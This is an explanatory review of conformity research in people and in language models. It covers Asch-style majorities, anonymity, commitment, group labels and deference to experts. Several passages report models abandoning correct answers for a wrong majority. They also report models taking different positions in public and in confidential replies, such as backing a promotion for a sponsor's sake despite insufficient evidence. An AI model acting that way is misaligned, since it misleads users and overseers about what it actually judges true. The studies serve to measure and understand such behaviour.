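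It is also unclear whether switching under certainty was sycophantic. In the main experiment, the user expressed no opinion for the model to flatter, and only asked it to consider an alternative, re-evaluate the question and decide. A model might take such a request as a hint that its first answer was wrong, and if it switched for that reason, it would be following an implied instruction. In other versions, the user favoured the new option or attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, and models generally switched more often. Guo and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability to authority, but experts are more likely to be right, so a model that weighs evidence should also defer to them more.

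The six models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* are more recent still, and include GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their use of words that they sometimes chose when alone rose by 49 percentage points with ten other participants and by 22 with one. The rise was smaller for near-synonyms that they had never used alone, perhaps partly because the same pull changes a percentage more when the percentage starts nearer 50%.

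Most of the growth came with the first five participants, and the average changed by less than three points between five and ten. The models may have treated the later participants as adding little independent evidence. But pressure to agree could also level off as a group grows, and Deutsch and Gerard note that Asch found three confederates about as effective as eight.

### Making accuracy matter

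Varying both uncertainty and the importance of being right is more revealing. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) did this with people in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*. According to Franzen and Mader, 90 participants did two eyewitness tasks, one with a line-up and one with descriptions of male figures, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants were given easy versions of the tasks and others hard ones. Some could win $20 by scoring in the top 12 per cent, while the rest had no reward for accuracy.

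On the easy tasks, participants without a reward conformed at about Asch's rate, and the reward cut the error rate by about half, to 15 per cent. On the hard tasks, the reward increased conformity, and Baron and colleagues found the same increase in a second study.

As with the francs in Bern, a reward for being right should reduce conformity in a person who sees the right answer but goes along with the group to avoid standing out. If the task is hard, he is less committed to his own answer and may give in more easily, but the reward still gives him no reason to conform more. A person who uses the others as evidence does have a reason, because he now has more to gain from their help. The fall in conformity on easy tasks therefore suggests normative influence, and the rise on hard ones suggests informational influence. Easy tasks alone would have shown only normative influence, and an average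 over both kinds of task might have shown no effect.

The interaction also avoids the problem with percentages. They can make a constant pull look stronger when someone is unsure, but changing the scale cannot turn a decrease into an increase.

The evidence is still fairly thin. Franzen and Mader split 90 people across four conditions, only about 22 in each, and warn that the small sample might explain the different effects. The reward may also have made people nervous, and nervous people might copy others on a hard task even if they don't think the others are especially well informed.

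Later studies of payment only partly agree with the earlier results. Franzen and Mader found less conformity when they paid people for correct judgments of lines, which fits the result for easy tasks. Conformity disappeared with payment in Fujita and Mori's experiment, which also fits, though some subjects may have noticed the trick with the glasses. Bhanot and Williamson's findings with trivia questions fit the result for hard tasks. But Andersson and colleagues found that paying individuals reduced conformity in predicting stock prices, which is not an easy task. Perhaps the payment made people consider how little other people's forecasts were worth, which would fit the sixth hypothesis. Bazazi and colleagues found more conformity in an estimation task when people earned money individually than when they earned it collectively. They compared two kinds of payment, so their result does not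 show how either compares with no payment.

Nobody appears to have run a version of this experiment on language models. Zhu et al. and Guo et al. both cite Baron et al., but neither varied the importance of accuracy. Zhu et al. say that people, unlike their models, conform less when they are uncertain, whereas Baron et al. found that people conformed more on hard tasks when accuracy mattered. Bito et al. raised the stakes in one version of their vote by making it count towards a performance review, but the vote had no correct answer, so the higher stakes could not reward accuracy.

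An experimenter could tell a model either that a patient's treatment depends on its answer or that the question is only for practice, and use questions that are easy or hard for the model when it answers alone. If high stakes made the model follow a wrong majority less on the easy questions and more on the hard ones, a simple habit of agreeing would explain the result poorly. However, mentioning a patient might make the model reason for longer and become more confident in the answers it gives alone, so the experimenter would also have to measure those answers under both descriptions.

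## Whether it matters who sees the answer

Hiding a person's answer from the group, as in Kelman's test for compliance, separates the two influences more directly. Secrecy should weaken normative influence, but the person still learns what everyone else thinks, so informational influence should stay about the same. If people conform far less in secret, most of their conformity came from wanting to avoid open disagreement.

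### Answering from a booth

Deutsch and Gerard tested this on 101 psychology students at New York University. Each student judged two series of 18 sets of lines, one with the lines in view and the other from memory. The majority gave a wrong answer on 12 sets in each series, so a student could go along with a wrong answer up to 24 times.

In the face-to-face condition, a student sat with three confederates and everyone answered aloud, much as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous condition, four real subjects sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and watched panels of lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. The experimenter told each of them that they were Subject No. 3, and said that complicated wiring kept the numbers from matching the seats. A hidden accomplice controlled the lights for Subjects 1, 2 and 4, so each subject faced a unanimous wrong majority.

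The students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction when face to face and 5.92 in the booths, a fall from about 30 to 25 per cent of critical trials. People who judge such lines alone make almost no errors, at least with the lines in view, so roughly five-sixths of the effect remained in the booths. Deutsch and Gerard took the fall as evidence of normative influence, and thought the remaining errors probably came from treating the others' answers as information.

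The true share of conformity that survives anonymity may be lower, because many of the students did not realise that they were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard had assumed the set-up would make this clear, and learned otherwise from questionnaires afterwards. They blamed their own procedure. For these students, the booth only shielded them from raised eyebrows and looks of amazement.

The booths also replaced three people speaking with three lights on a panel, which were probably less convincing as evidence, especially after the experimenter had mentioned complicated wiring. Some of the fall in conformity could therefore be due to weaker informational influence.

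The difference may also be unreliable. Deutsch and Gerard report that it was significant at the .001 level, but each condition had only 13 subjects. With so few people, a gap of 1.16 errors could reach that level only if their totals had a standard deviation of about one error. Among Asch's subjects, the standard deviation was about four, on half as many critical trials. If the New York students varied that much, chance could easily have produced the gap. Students in the booths also made fewer errors in the two other comparisons the experiment allows, which somewhat supports an effect. But when Bond and Smith compared experiments decades later, they found no significant difference between public and private answers.

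### Theatre tickets

In another condition, 15 students in the booths heard that they belonged to one of 20 competing groups. Each member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. These students averaged 12.47 errors, over half the possible total and more than twice as many as the students in the booths who had no prize to win.

The result is surprising because a student who saw the right line and named the wrong one added an error to the group's score. Deutsch and Gerard attributed it to normative influence. Seven of the 15 students offered a prize wrote afterwards, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, compared with none of the 13 students who were not offered one.

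If that explanation is right, secrecy does not remove normative influence. A person can feel that he owes the group his agreement even when it will never find out how he voted. Deutsch and Gerard counted a person's expectations of himself as a source of normative influence, so the 5.92 errors they recorded in the booths may be partly due to it.

The prize may also have made the majority more believable, since people who want theatre tickets have a reason to look carefully at the lines. Deutsch and Gerard expected no such effect, but they did not check what the students thought. The remarks about obligation make their explanation more likely, though fewer than half of the group made such remarks.

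### Writing the answer down first

Some students wrote down their judgment of each set of lines before they learned what the others had chosen. In the self-commitment condition, they wrote on a sheet of paper, which they did not sign and later threw away. In the public commitment condition, they signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter after each series. Another group used a Magic Pad, a writing pad they erased after each judgment by lifting its plastic cover.

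| What the students did first | Errors face to face | Errors in the booths |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it clean | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Wrote nothing, with a prize for the group | not tested | 12.47 |

Writing answers on paper reduced errors far more than anonymity did. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted this as normative influence working in the opposite direction, because a person who has committed himself to an answer feels pressure to stand by it, from himself and from anyone else who knows. They had predicted that a public commitment would be stronger than a private one, but signing the sheet made no difference in the booths, and face to face the students who signed made slightly more errors. They suspected that students with unsigned sheets still thought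 somebody might read them. They used the pad to avoid this problem, because students could be sure that nobody else would ever know what they had written on it. It had a weaker effect than paper, as they had expected.

The commitment conditions do not test motive any more cleanly than the booths do. A student who has to write an answer must look at the lines and decide before hearing anyone else, and the note then preserves that judgment. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledged that the pad kept students from misremembering what they had first thought. Among the students who used paper in the booths, judging from memory produced no more errors overall than judging with the lines in view. Their notes had given them better evidence, which would make the majority's answers less informative even to a student who did not mind changing his mind.

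### A vote between two fruits

Bito and colleagues based their ballot for language models on this experiment. Their change is cleaner than using a booth because the wording of the other people's opinions stays exactly the same.

Each model voted for either the fruit assigned to it or the one the others preferred. Bito and colleagues ran every condition with both assignments of the fruits and averaged the results, in case a model favored one fruit. Their conformity rate is the share of all votes that went to the fruit the others preferred.

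The table shows how conformity changed when the ballot was named, when the vote counted in a performance review, when the others were regular team-mates, and when the others had seen the room. The last condition tests informational influence.

| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Regular team-mates | Others had seen the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | more conformity | more | more | more |
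| GPT-4o mini | more | more | more | more |
| Gemini 2.5 | more | more | more | more |
| GPT-5.1 | almost no change | much more | more | more |
| Llama 3.1 70B | more | more | already 100% | more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no change | no change | no change | no change |

All six models now have successors, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current systems. Averages would have hidden large differences between the models. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to having its name on the ballot, but agreed far more often when the vote counted in its review. Llama 3.1 8B kept to its assigned fruit throughout, even when the others knew more about the room. The other four conformed more whenever a condition gave them a reason to and their conformity could still increase.

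The changes under a named ballot fit the functional definition of normative influence, but they do not show that the same models would misstate a fact because colleagues were watching. Participants in Asch's classroom and in the booths had to name a visibly wrong line to agree with the group, whereas here the model departs from a preference that is only a sentence in its prompt. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions and found that whether the user would see the answer made little difference.

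Most of the models ran at or near temperature zero, so the 120 repeats of each condition were nearly identical. Each condition is therefore close to a test of two prompts, one for each assignment of the fruits, and the averaged rate will tend to be near 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A slight change in the probability a model gives an answer can flip every vote if it crosses the halfway point, while a larger change that does not cross it will not affect the rate.

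*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* avoids this by setting the temperature to 1 and asking each question 100 times in new conversations, with the options in random order. The replies then vary, and their frequencies estimate how strongly the model leans each way. The same procedure would show whether a named ballot raised the frequency of an answer from 10 to 30 per cent, a change that would not show up in near-identical replies.

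A model could also reasonably take the sentence about the performance review as a hint about how to vote. The prompt does not specify what the reviewer wants, but since there is no correct fruit, the vote offers little to assess except whether the model went along with its colleagues. Following this implied instruction may be why GPT-5.1 reacted to the review and not to the named ballot.

The opposite sentence, which says that the vote will not count in a review, can also affect the vote. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with the others every time under a plain named ballot, so the prospect of a review could not have raised its rate. The difference in the table presumably arose because the reassurance lowered it. A third version that did not mention reviews would show which sentence had the effect, and Bito and colleagues already had such a version in the plain named ballot.

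### Popular speakers and green shirts

Bito and colleagues also tested whether a speaker's popularity would make models follow that speaker. They added a record of two past discussions, about a meeting time and a wall colour. In both, "agent_57" spoke first, several others agreed, and the group voted by a large margin for agent_57's proposal. The prompt then reported that either agent_57 or someone who was not in the record wanted the other fruit. Four models agreed with agent_57 more often than with the unknown speaker, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had not responded to anything else. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B did not.

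The record is a cue about approval because it shows whom the group likes to support. But it also shows that agent_57 is good at proposing things the group will like, which is relevant to choosing a fruit for the group's room. A model influenced by evidence but not by approval could follow agent_57 for that reason.

In the last test, the record also mentioned what people were wearing. Agent_57 had a green shirt. A new speaker, who had not joined the earlier discussions, then gave an opinion while wearing green or yellow. Three models agreed more with the speaker in green, one agreed more with the speaker in yellow, and two never agreed with either. Bito and colleagues suggest that influence can spread through an irrelevant attribute, though they admit the results are less clear than for popularity. With so few distinct prompts, three models against one is very weak evidence. One of agent_57's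 supporters also wore green in the record, so a model might have treated the colour as a sign of whose side the new speaker was on.

### Two directions inside one model

Finally, Bito and colleagues looked for a difference between the two kinds of conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers recorded these vectors just before the model produced its vote. They subtracted the vector for the secret ballot from the vector for the named ballot to get a direction for publicness. To get a direction for information, they subtracted the vector for peers who had not seen the room from the vector for peers who had seen it.

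Bito and colleagues compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below zero up to about the 25th layer and rose sharply in the last five layers. They attribute this rise to the steps that any final answer requires. They conclude that different mechanisms may drive the two kinds of conformity, but describe the analysis as unfinished.

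The difference may only reflect what the sentences were about. Each direction captures everything that distinguishes one prompt from the other, and even a model that never conformed would represent a sentence about ballots differently from one about wall colour and lighting. A better comparison would include several differently worded sentences about publicness. If these shared a direction that sentences about information lacked, and adding that direction to a secret-ballot prompt made the model agree more, the evidence for a separate mechanism would be much stronger.

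### What counts as a model's private answer

A person who has left the room can write down a private opinion while still remembering what the group said. Asking a model again in a new conversation removes both the audience and the evidence from the majority's answers, so a return to the original answer would not show that the model had only been complying.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, used separate conversations in this way. YS assigned 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy, such as a full-time return to the office. Each agent first gave its true opinion without seeing any group discussion, then took part in one. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of the objectors made supportive or neutral public statements. YS describes this as public conformity despite private opposition. But YS did not ask for the agents' private views again after the discussion,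 so an agent that had been persuaded would look the same. YS also told the objectors in their prompts that they wanted to fit in. Without that goal and the description of an apparent consensus, the rates were still 52 to 92 per cent, so the instruction was not the whole cause.

A sound test keeps the discussion in the prompt the same and changes only who will read the reply. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, did this with ten models in two-agent debates about a promotion, a political bill and a manuscript submission. At every turn, an agent gave one reply for the other agent to read and another that the prompt described as confidential and that never entered the debate.

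With no added pressure, the targeted agent took different positions in public and in confidence on about 3 per cent of turns. The figure was 40 per cent when the prompt gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing openly or something to gain by agreeing. It was only 0.5 per cent when the context supported the agent's own position, so the promise of confidentiality does not by itself make models change their answers. Under pressure, Claude Opus 4.6 took different positions on 9 per cent of turns and Gemini 3.1 Pro on over 90 per cent. In one confidential reply, an agent said it had publicly supported a promotion out of regard for its sponsor, although the evidence for the promotion was insufficient.

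This is better evidence of normative influence than the fruit vote, since the questions have more substance and the model has the same information for both replies. But it concerns a single influential partner rather than a majority. As in the fruit vote, a model might also just be playing the role that the prompt gives it. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues claim only that the reply depends on who is supposed to read it, and do not treat the confidential reply as the model's true belief.

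Privacy seems to matter less when a question has a correct answer. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents different clues to a shared problem and let them discuss it. In each round, they also asked each agent the question separately, showing it the same discussion and telling it that nobody would see its answer. Of the four models in a follow-up experiment, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash, only GPT-4o mini gave different answers in public and in private.

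Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as "withholding" dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority in one round and states the majority's answer in the next. The rate they report therefore includes agents that sincerely changed their minds between the two rounds. Mansuri and colleagues measure that change separately, as "internalization", and only withholding without internalization resembles public compliance.

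Private answers can follow the group more than public ones. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the other seven answered the question privately, with the recent discussion still in view. Once the false claim had appeared, they gave it as their private answer in 52 per cent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 20 per cent. In public, they more often hedged or ignored the claim.

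The private question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been reporting what the others said. Huang and colleagues checked this by asking again for the agent's own view, and the share of agents giving the false answer at the end fell from 59 to 53 per cent. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no further difference. Because the error is more common in private, too much trust in a repeated claim explains it better than fear of the group does. However, the false claim came from a minority, and a unanimous majority might have a different effect.

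None of these private answers was entirely private, because a researcher reads every reply, just as the experimenter recorded every button press in the booths. This matters more for a model, because any approval that shaped its habits came from raters who read its answers during training, not from fellow participants. A habit learned that way could persist when the prompt says the group will not see the reply. A difference between public and private answers is therefore evidence of normative influence, but finding no difference does not rule it out.

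Experimenters also have to keep the privacy of the other participants' answers constant. If a prompt says that all answers are public, a model may infer that the others were under pressure too, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Models do seem to make such inferences. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) describes agents that abandoned correct answers after reading ambiguous public comments, because they misjudged what their peers privately believed. Showing them the peers' recorded private answers often corrected the mistake. The sentence about secrecy should therefore apply only to the model's own reply.

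### When the first answer is still in view

To know whether a majority changed a model's answer, an experimenter needs the answer the model gives alone. If the experimenter asks for it first and then introduces the majority in the same conversation, the first answer stays in the model's context, much like the sheet of paper in front of a student in the booths.

Ni and Zou (2026) measured how much this matters in *Silent Dissent*. They used two-step factual questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer. In three versions of the test, the conversation showed the model's earlier answer, replaced it with the note "(answer submitted)", or included no earlier answer. The table shows the share of these questions on which the model adopted the peers' answer.

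| Model | Own answer in view | Own answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Depending on the method, Qwen3.5-4B appears either almost immune to the majority or almost unable to resist it. Having already answered did not make it any more resistant once the text of its answer was gone.

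Kumaran and colleagues found a similar effect with a single adviser. When the adviser contradicted Gemma 3 12B, the model changed its answer in 39 per cent of trials if it could see its first answer and in 85 per cent if it could not. They also tested whether a model was just copying the answer it was shown. In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, they sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the false answer in about 75 per cent of trials but its real answer in only 9 per cent, so its final answer still depended on the question.

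A model that can see its earlier answer might stick to it because it has learned to be consistent with itself, which is close to what Deutsch and Gerard meant by commitment. Or it may count the earlier answer as additional evidence. That would be double counting, since the answer came from knowledge the model still has.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by taking the solo answer in a separate conversation, because a model carries nothing over from one conversation to another. Asch had to use different students for his solo judgments because human subjects remember what they said. The same method doesn't work for the private answer, because the majority's answers must stay in the prompt.

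Researchers who leave a model's first answer in view cannot safely assume that this only lowers the measured conformity rate, because Llama 3.1 8B conformed more when its own answer was in view. Ni and Zou used a different format for Llama, putting the peers' answers and the request to answer again together in the user's turn. The request may have led the model to treat its first answer as wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

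## Whether it matters who the majority is

A description of a majority can convey how reliable its members are and whether they belong to the same group as the person deciding. Reliability bears on the truth, so six historians who name King's College are better evidence than six tourists and should have more influence on anyone trying to get the answer right. Group membership may not, since six members of one's own quiz team are no better evidence than six members of a rival team unless the teams differ in what they know. If an answer changes with membership while reliability stays the same, evidence alone does not explain the change.

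### Psychology students and ancient historians

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, varied both who the majority were and whether they would hear the subject's answer. According to Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a set of student flashcards, 50 psychology students judged lines after three confederates, who gave the same wrong answer on nine of 18 trials. The experimenter introduced the confederates as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. Some subjects answered aloud, while others wrote everyone else's answers on a score sheet and privately added their own.

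In public, subjects went along with the psychology students on 58 per cent of critical trials and with the ancient historians on 8 per cent. In private, the rate was about 33 per cent (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018, *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*). According to the flashcards, the two groups of confederates no longer differed significantly in private.

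Soffer and colleagues also cite a rate of 32 per cent from this experiment when nobody had a group label. The flashcards give 32 per cent as the overall rate across the four conditions, all of which had labels. The arithmetic supports the flashcards, because if the conditions were equal in size, an overall rate of 32 per cent and public rates of 58 and 8 per cent imply a private rate of about 31 per cent, close to the reported 33. The experiment therefore seems to have had no unlabelled baseline. The Sarajevo experiment did have one, and its results fell both above and below it, which suggests that group membership can both raise and lower conformity.

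Ancient historians can judge lines as well as psychologists can, so treating the majority's answers as evidence is a poor explanation for a gap of 50 points. If the subjects had believed that psychology students were better judges of length, they should also have followed them more in private. That the gap disappeared in private therefore looks like strong evidence of normative influence. However, Abrams and colleagues argued that a person who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider. In that case, the private condition removed some of the sense of membership as well as the audience. Each condition also had only about a dozen subjects.

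Sowden and colleagues dealt with the first problem by having everyone in the room type some answers and speak others, so that typing did not single anyone out. Their 21 subjects, all women, conformed in private and more so in public. Sowden and colleagues did not vary which group the confederates belonged to, so it is still unclear whether Abrams's gap would disappear under the better procedure.

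### A partner who gives way

An experiment can also hold a partner's reliability fixed and vary how the partner has treated the participant. In *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants watch a series of dots, mark where the first dot had appeared and rate their confidence. Participants then saw a partner's estimate. The participant could revise their own estimate on half the trials, and the partner could revise theirs on the other half.

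Each participant worked in turn with four partners, presented as two people and two computers. A program controlled all four, and their first estimates were equally accurate. One "person" and one "computer" moved a long way towards the participant's estimate when they revised, while the other two barely moved.

Participants moved further towards a partner who had moved towards them on the previous trial, but only when they believed the partner was human. In a regression, the effect of the partner's yielding was 0.17 for supposed humans and 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, for supposed computers. Low confidence made participants revise more with both kinds of partner.

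Perceived accuracy does not explain this difference. Participants rated the two human partners about equally accurate, and rated themselves as less accurate than the stubborn one. If they had been following the evidence, they should have moved more towards the stubborn partner, but they moved less. Mahmoodi and colleagues interpret the difference as reciprocity, a social norm unrelated to accuracy. The result is one of the cleaner separations of informational and normative influence in people, though repaying a single partner differs from giving in to a majority.

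Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to changing one's mind, tracked confidence whether the partner was a person or a computer. It also tracked the combination of confidence and the partner's earlier yielding, but only when the partner was a person. The temporoparietal junction, associated with thinking about other minds, responded to how far a human partner had moved. Its coupling with the cingulate region was strongest when the partner had yielded a lot and the participant was unsure.

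The scans suggest that the two influences have partly different sources and come together in one region before a person revises. The evidence is modest, because the result for the combination barely reached significance and a whole-brain search found no region that tracked the partner's yielding. Scans also cannot show whether the same neurons handle both influences.

### An ally in the room

Asch found that when one other person gave the correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority, even though that person could be a stranger. The subjects felt warmly towards this ally but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

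An ally's answer is evidence that the subject is seeing correctly, so the fall in errors does not by itself show that the subject had feared standing alone. Asch therefore tried dissenters who disagreed with both the majority and the subject. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one nearer the right length, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter chose the worst line, errors fell to 9 per cent. This dissenter did not support the correct answer, so relief from social pressure is a more natural explanation. Even so, seeing one person judge so badly might have led subjects to doubt the others' eyesight too.

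Asch also took away the ally's support after six trials. When the ally joined the majority, errors quickly rose to about the level they reach without any ally. When he left for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. In both cases the subject then faced a unanimous majority, but only a partner who changed sides cast doubt on his own earlier answers.

### Blue and green

A *minimal group* is defined by an arbitrary label unrelated to competence, so it should be the best test of membership alone, although even an arbitrary label can change whom people trust. In *Peer influence*, Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey (2013) told 24 people that their responses to visual illusions made them "foreground perceivers", then had them estimate the number of dots on a screen after seeing another person's estimate. Participants gave the same number as an in-group member on 67.8 per cent of trials and as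 an out-group member on 65.4 per cent. The other person's estimates were always correct, so most of this agreement probably came from counting well, and only the 2.4-point gap shows the effect of the group.

Participants also rated the in-group as more trustworthy than the out-group (4.9 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), so they may have given its estimates more weight because they thought those estimates were better. A label about perception is also not quite arbitrary in a perceptual task.

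Soffer and colleagues used colours in tests of 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included school science questions, university-level exam questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn with rows of equals signs. In each trial, seven peers gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in a separate conversation. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model adopted the peers' answer.

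In the minimal-group condition, the system prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and said that the other participants were in either Group Blue or Group Green. Each peer's name was then followed by their group colour. In two other conditions, the labels distinguished AI assistants from human participants, or the model's own family from GPT models. The baseline had no labels.

| Condition | In-group majority | Out-group majority | In-group, with reasoning | Out-group, with reasoning |
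|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own colour or the other colour | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| No labels | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The models followed a majority of their own colour about four times as often as a majority of the other colour. The two prompts contained the same sentence about groups and differed only in the colour beside each name. Swapping blue and green changed the rates by less than a percentage point, so a preference for blue does not explain the difference. This is much stronger evidence than that from the shirt colours in Bito and colleagues' fruit vote.

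The evidence for the increase over the baseline is weaker than the evidence for the decrease. A majority of the same colour raised conformity by only 3.1 points, which was barely significant, and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, also distorts the averages. It conformed on 40.8 per cent of trials at baseline and less under every label, while none of the other 11 models exceeded 16.9 per cent at baseline. Without it, the in-group increase is somewhat larger and clearer.

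Soffer and colleagues call the decrease "out-group divergence" and write that models actively set themselves apart from outsiders. The rates do not support this for a unanimous majority. The models had answered all these questions correctly on their own, so a majority with no influence would have produced a rate near zero. The rate was 4.2 per cent, so a majority of the other colour still seems to have influenced the models slightly, which means they were discounting its answers rather than moving away from them.

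### Humans, assistants and GPT

The other two pairs of labels may give a model evidence about reliability. An AI assistant might well be more accurate than an ordinary participant on university physics, which would justify following seven assistants more often than seven humans. But assistants that resemble the model may share its errors, which would make their agreement less informative. The 5.6-point gap could therefore reflect evidence about reliability, group membership or both.

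Human majorities had about the same influence as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that preference training, which rewards attention to what people say, may have kept models from discounting human answers in the usual way. They also offer a simpler explanation, that models already treat unlabelled "participants" in a "study" as human. The result counts against the idea that models conform mainly to please people, because such models should have followed humans most.

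The models followed GPT less than half as often as they followed their own family, which is harder to justify as a judgment of reliability. GPT models have a reputation for being at least as capable as the small open models in this experiment, so a model with three or eight billion parameters had some reason to defer to seven of them. However, a model may be mistaken about which family is better, and the label did not specify a version.

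### An ally from the wrong group

When one unlabelled peer was an ally, meaning that it gave the correct answer, the average conformity rate hardly changed, going from 13.3 to 14.1 per cent. The effect differed with model size. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, and their rate kept falling with each additional ally, from 7.1 per cent with none to 0.3 per cent with four. Five of the smaller models conformed more with one ally than with none. The smaller models mostly stopped giving the wrong answer as allies approached or reached a majority of the seven peers, so their answers may have depended on how many peers gave each answer.

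Group labels changed what an ally did. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of label.

| Majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally replaces one vote against the model's answer with one vote for it. If the model gives that vote any weight, it should conform less, and if it ignores the vote, it should conform about as often as before. But when an outsider gave the correct answer, the models became more likely to follow their own group's mistake. This increase makes sense as a response to evidence only if the model treats an outsider's choice of an answer as a reason to think it wrong, and nothing in the prompt supports that.

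This is the best sign in the experiment that the models sometimes react against an out-group. Soffer and colleagues suggest that an ally from the other group draws attention to the boundary between the groups, which fits Turner's theory that people see themselves as group members more readily when two groups are present. The colour is easy to overlook when every peer is blue, but a single green peer makes it the most noticeable difference between the two answers.

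### Credentials that say little about physics

In a further test, Soffer and colleagues labelled peers by safety credential instead of by group. One pair of labels was "safety-aligned" and "unaligned", and the other was "safety-audited" and "unaudited". The researchers also told the model that it had a credential, told it that it lacked one, or did not mention its status. This separates the effect of the majority's credential from the effect of shared membership, because a model without a credential has the same status as a majority without one.

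| What the prompt said about the model | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Averaged over the first and last rows, a majority with the credential had an advantage of about 14 points and one that shared the model's standing had an advantage of about seven, so both properties affected the answers.

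The safety-audit credential provides some evidence about whether a system's answers are correct, because an "unaligned" system might give wrong answers on purpose, though the audit does not test knowledge of physics. The effect of shared standing is closer to the effect of colour. Telling a model that it lacks the credential could also lower its confidence, but lower confidence should have increased conformity to both majorities. On average, conformity increased only towards the majority without the credential.

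The highest rate in the study, 35.8 per cent, came when a model with a credential faced a wrong majority with the same credential and one correct ally without it. Without the ally, the rate was 23.5 per cent. The ally had a similar effect when the prompt did not mention the model's standing, raising the rate from 19.6 to 28.6 per cent. Group membership cannot fully explain that increase, because the model had no stated group to side with. Perhaps a low-status dissenter makes the majority's credential stand out, or perhaps the model treats an answer from an untrustworthy source as a sign that the answer is false.

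### Reasoning before the answer

All the results so far came from prompts that asked for a letter and no explanation. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason first, the baseline rate halved, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. They conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects, because an in-group majority no longer raised the average rate significantly above the baseline, and an out-group majority no longer lowered it.

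That is somewhat overstated. The direct comparison between in-group and out-group majorities was still clearly significant, at 8.1 against 5.6 per cent on average and 8.0 against 4.8 for colours. Only the difference between AI assistants and humans had almost disappeared. An outsider's correct answer no longer increased conformity overall, though a very small increase remained for colours.

Reasoning makes a model better at these tasks and so probably more confident in its own answer, which would weaken any kind of outside influence. The reduction in conformity therefore does not show that the lost conformity was social. However, the rates measured without reasoning overstate how often a model that reasons by default would conform.

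### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, varied the apparent reliability of the source much more openly. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets: reading comprehension (BoolQ), multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) and moral judgment (ETHICS). The user's message attributed a single answer to friends, domain experts or other language models, in groups of one, three, five or nine. That answer was right about half the time, whoever gave it.

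With nine sources, the models gave the sources' wrong answer at these rates:

| Questions | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same effect as other language models. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. When answering alone, the models got 10 to 12 per cent of the reading questions wrong, so nine other language models added only a few percentage points, while nine experts roughly tripled the errors.

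In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models changed their solo answers on only 4 to 13 per cent of questions. When the human was an expert, 81 to 95 per cent of those changes were to the expert's answer, depending on the question set. When the human was a friend, only 28 to 40 per cent were to the friend's answer, so the models switched to the other language model's answer more often. The user had asked these friends and was presumably on good terms with them, so a model that tended to please users might have favoured their answers.

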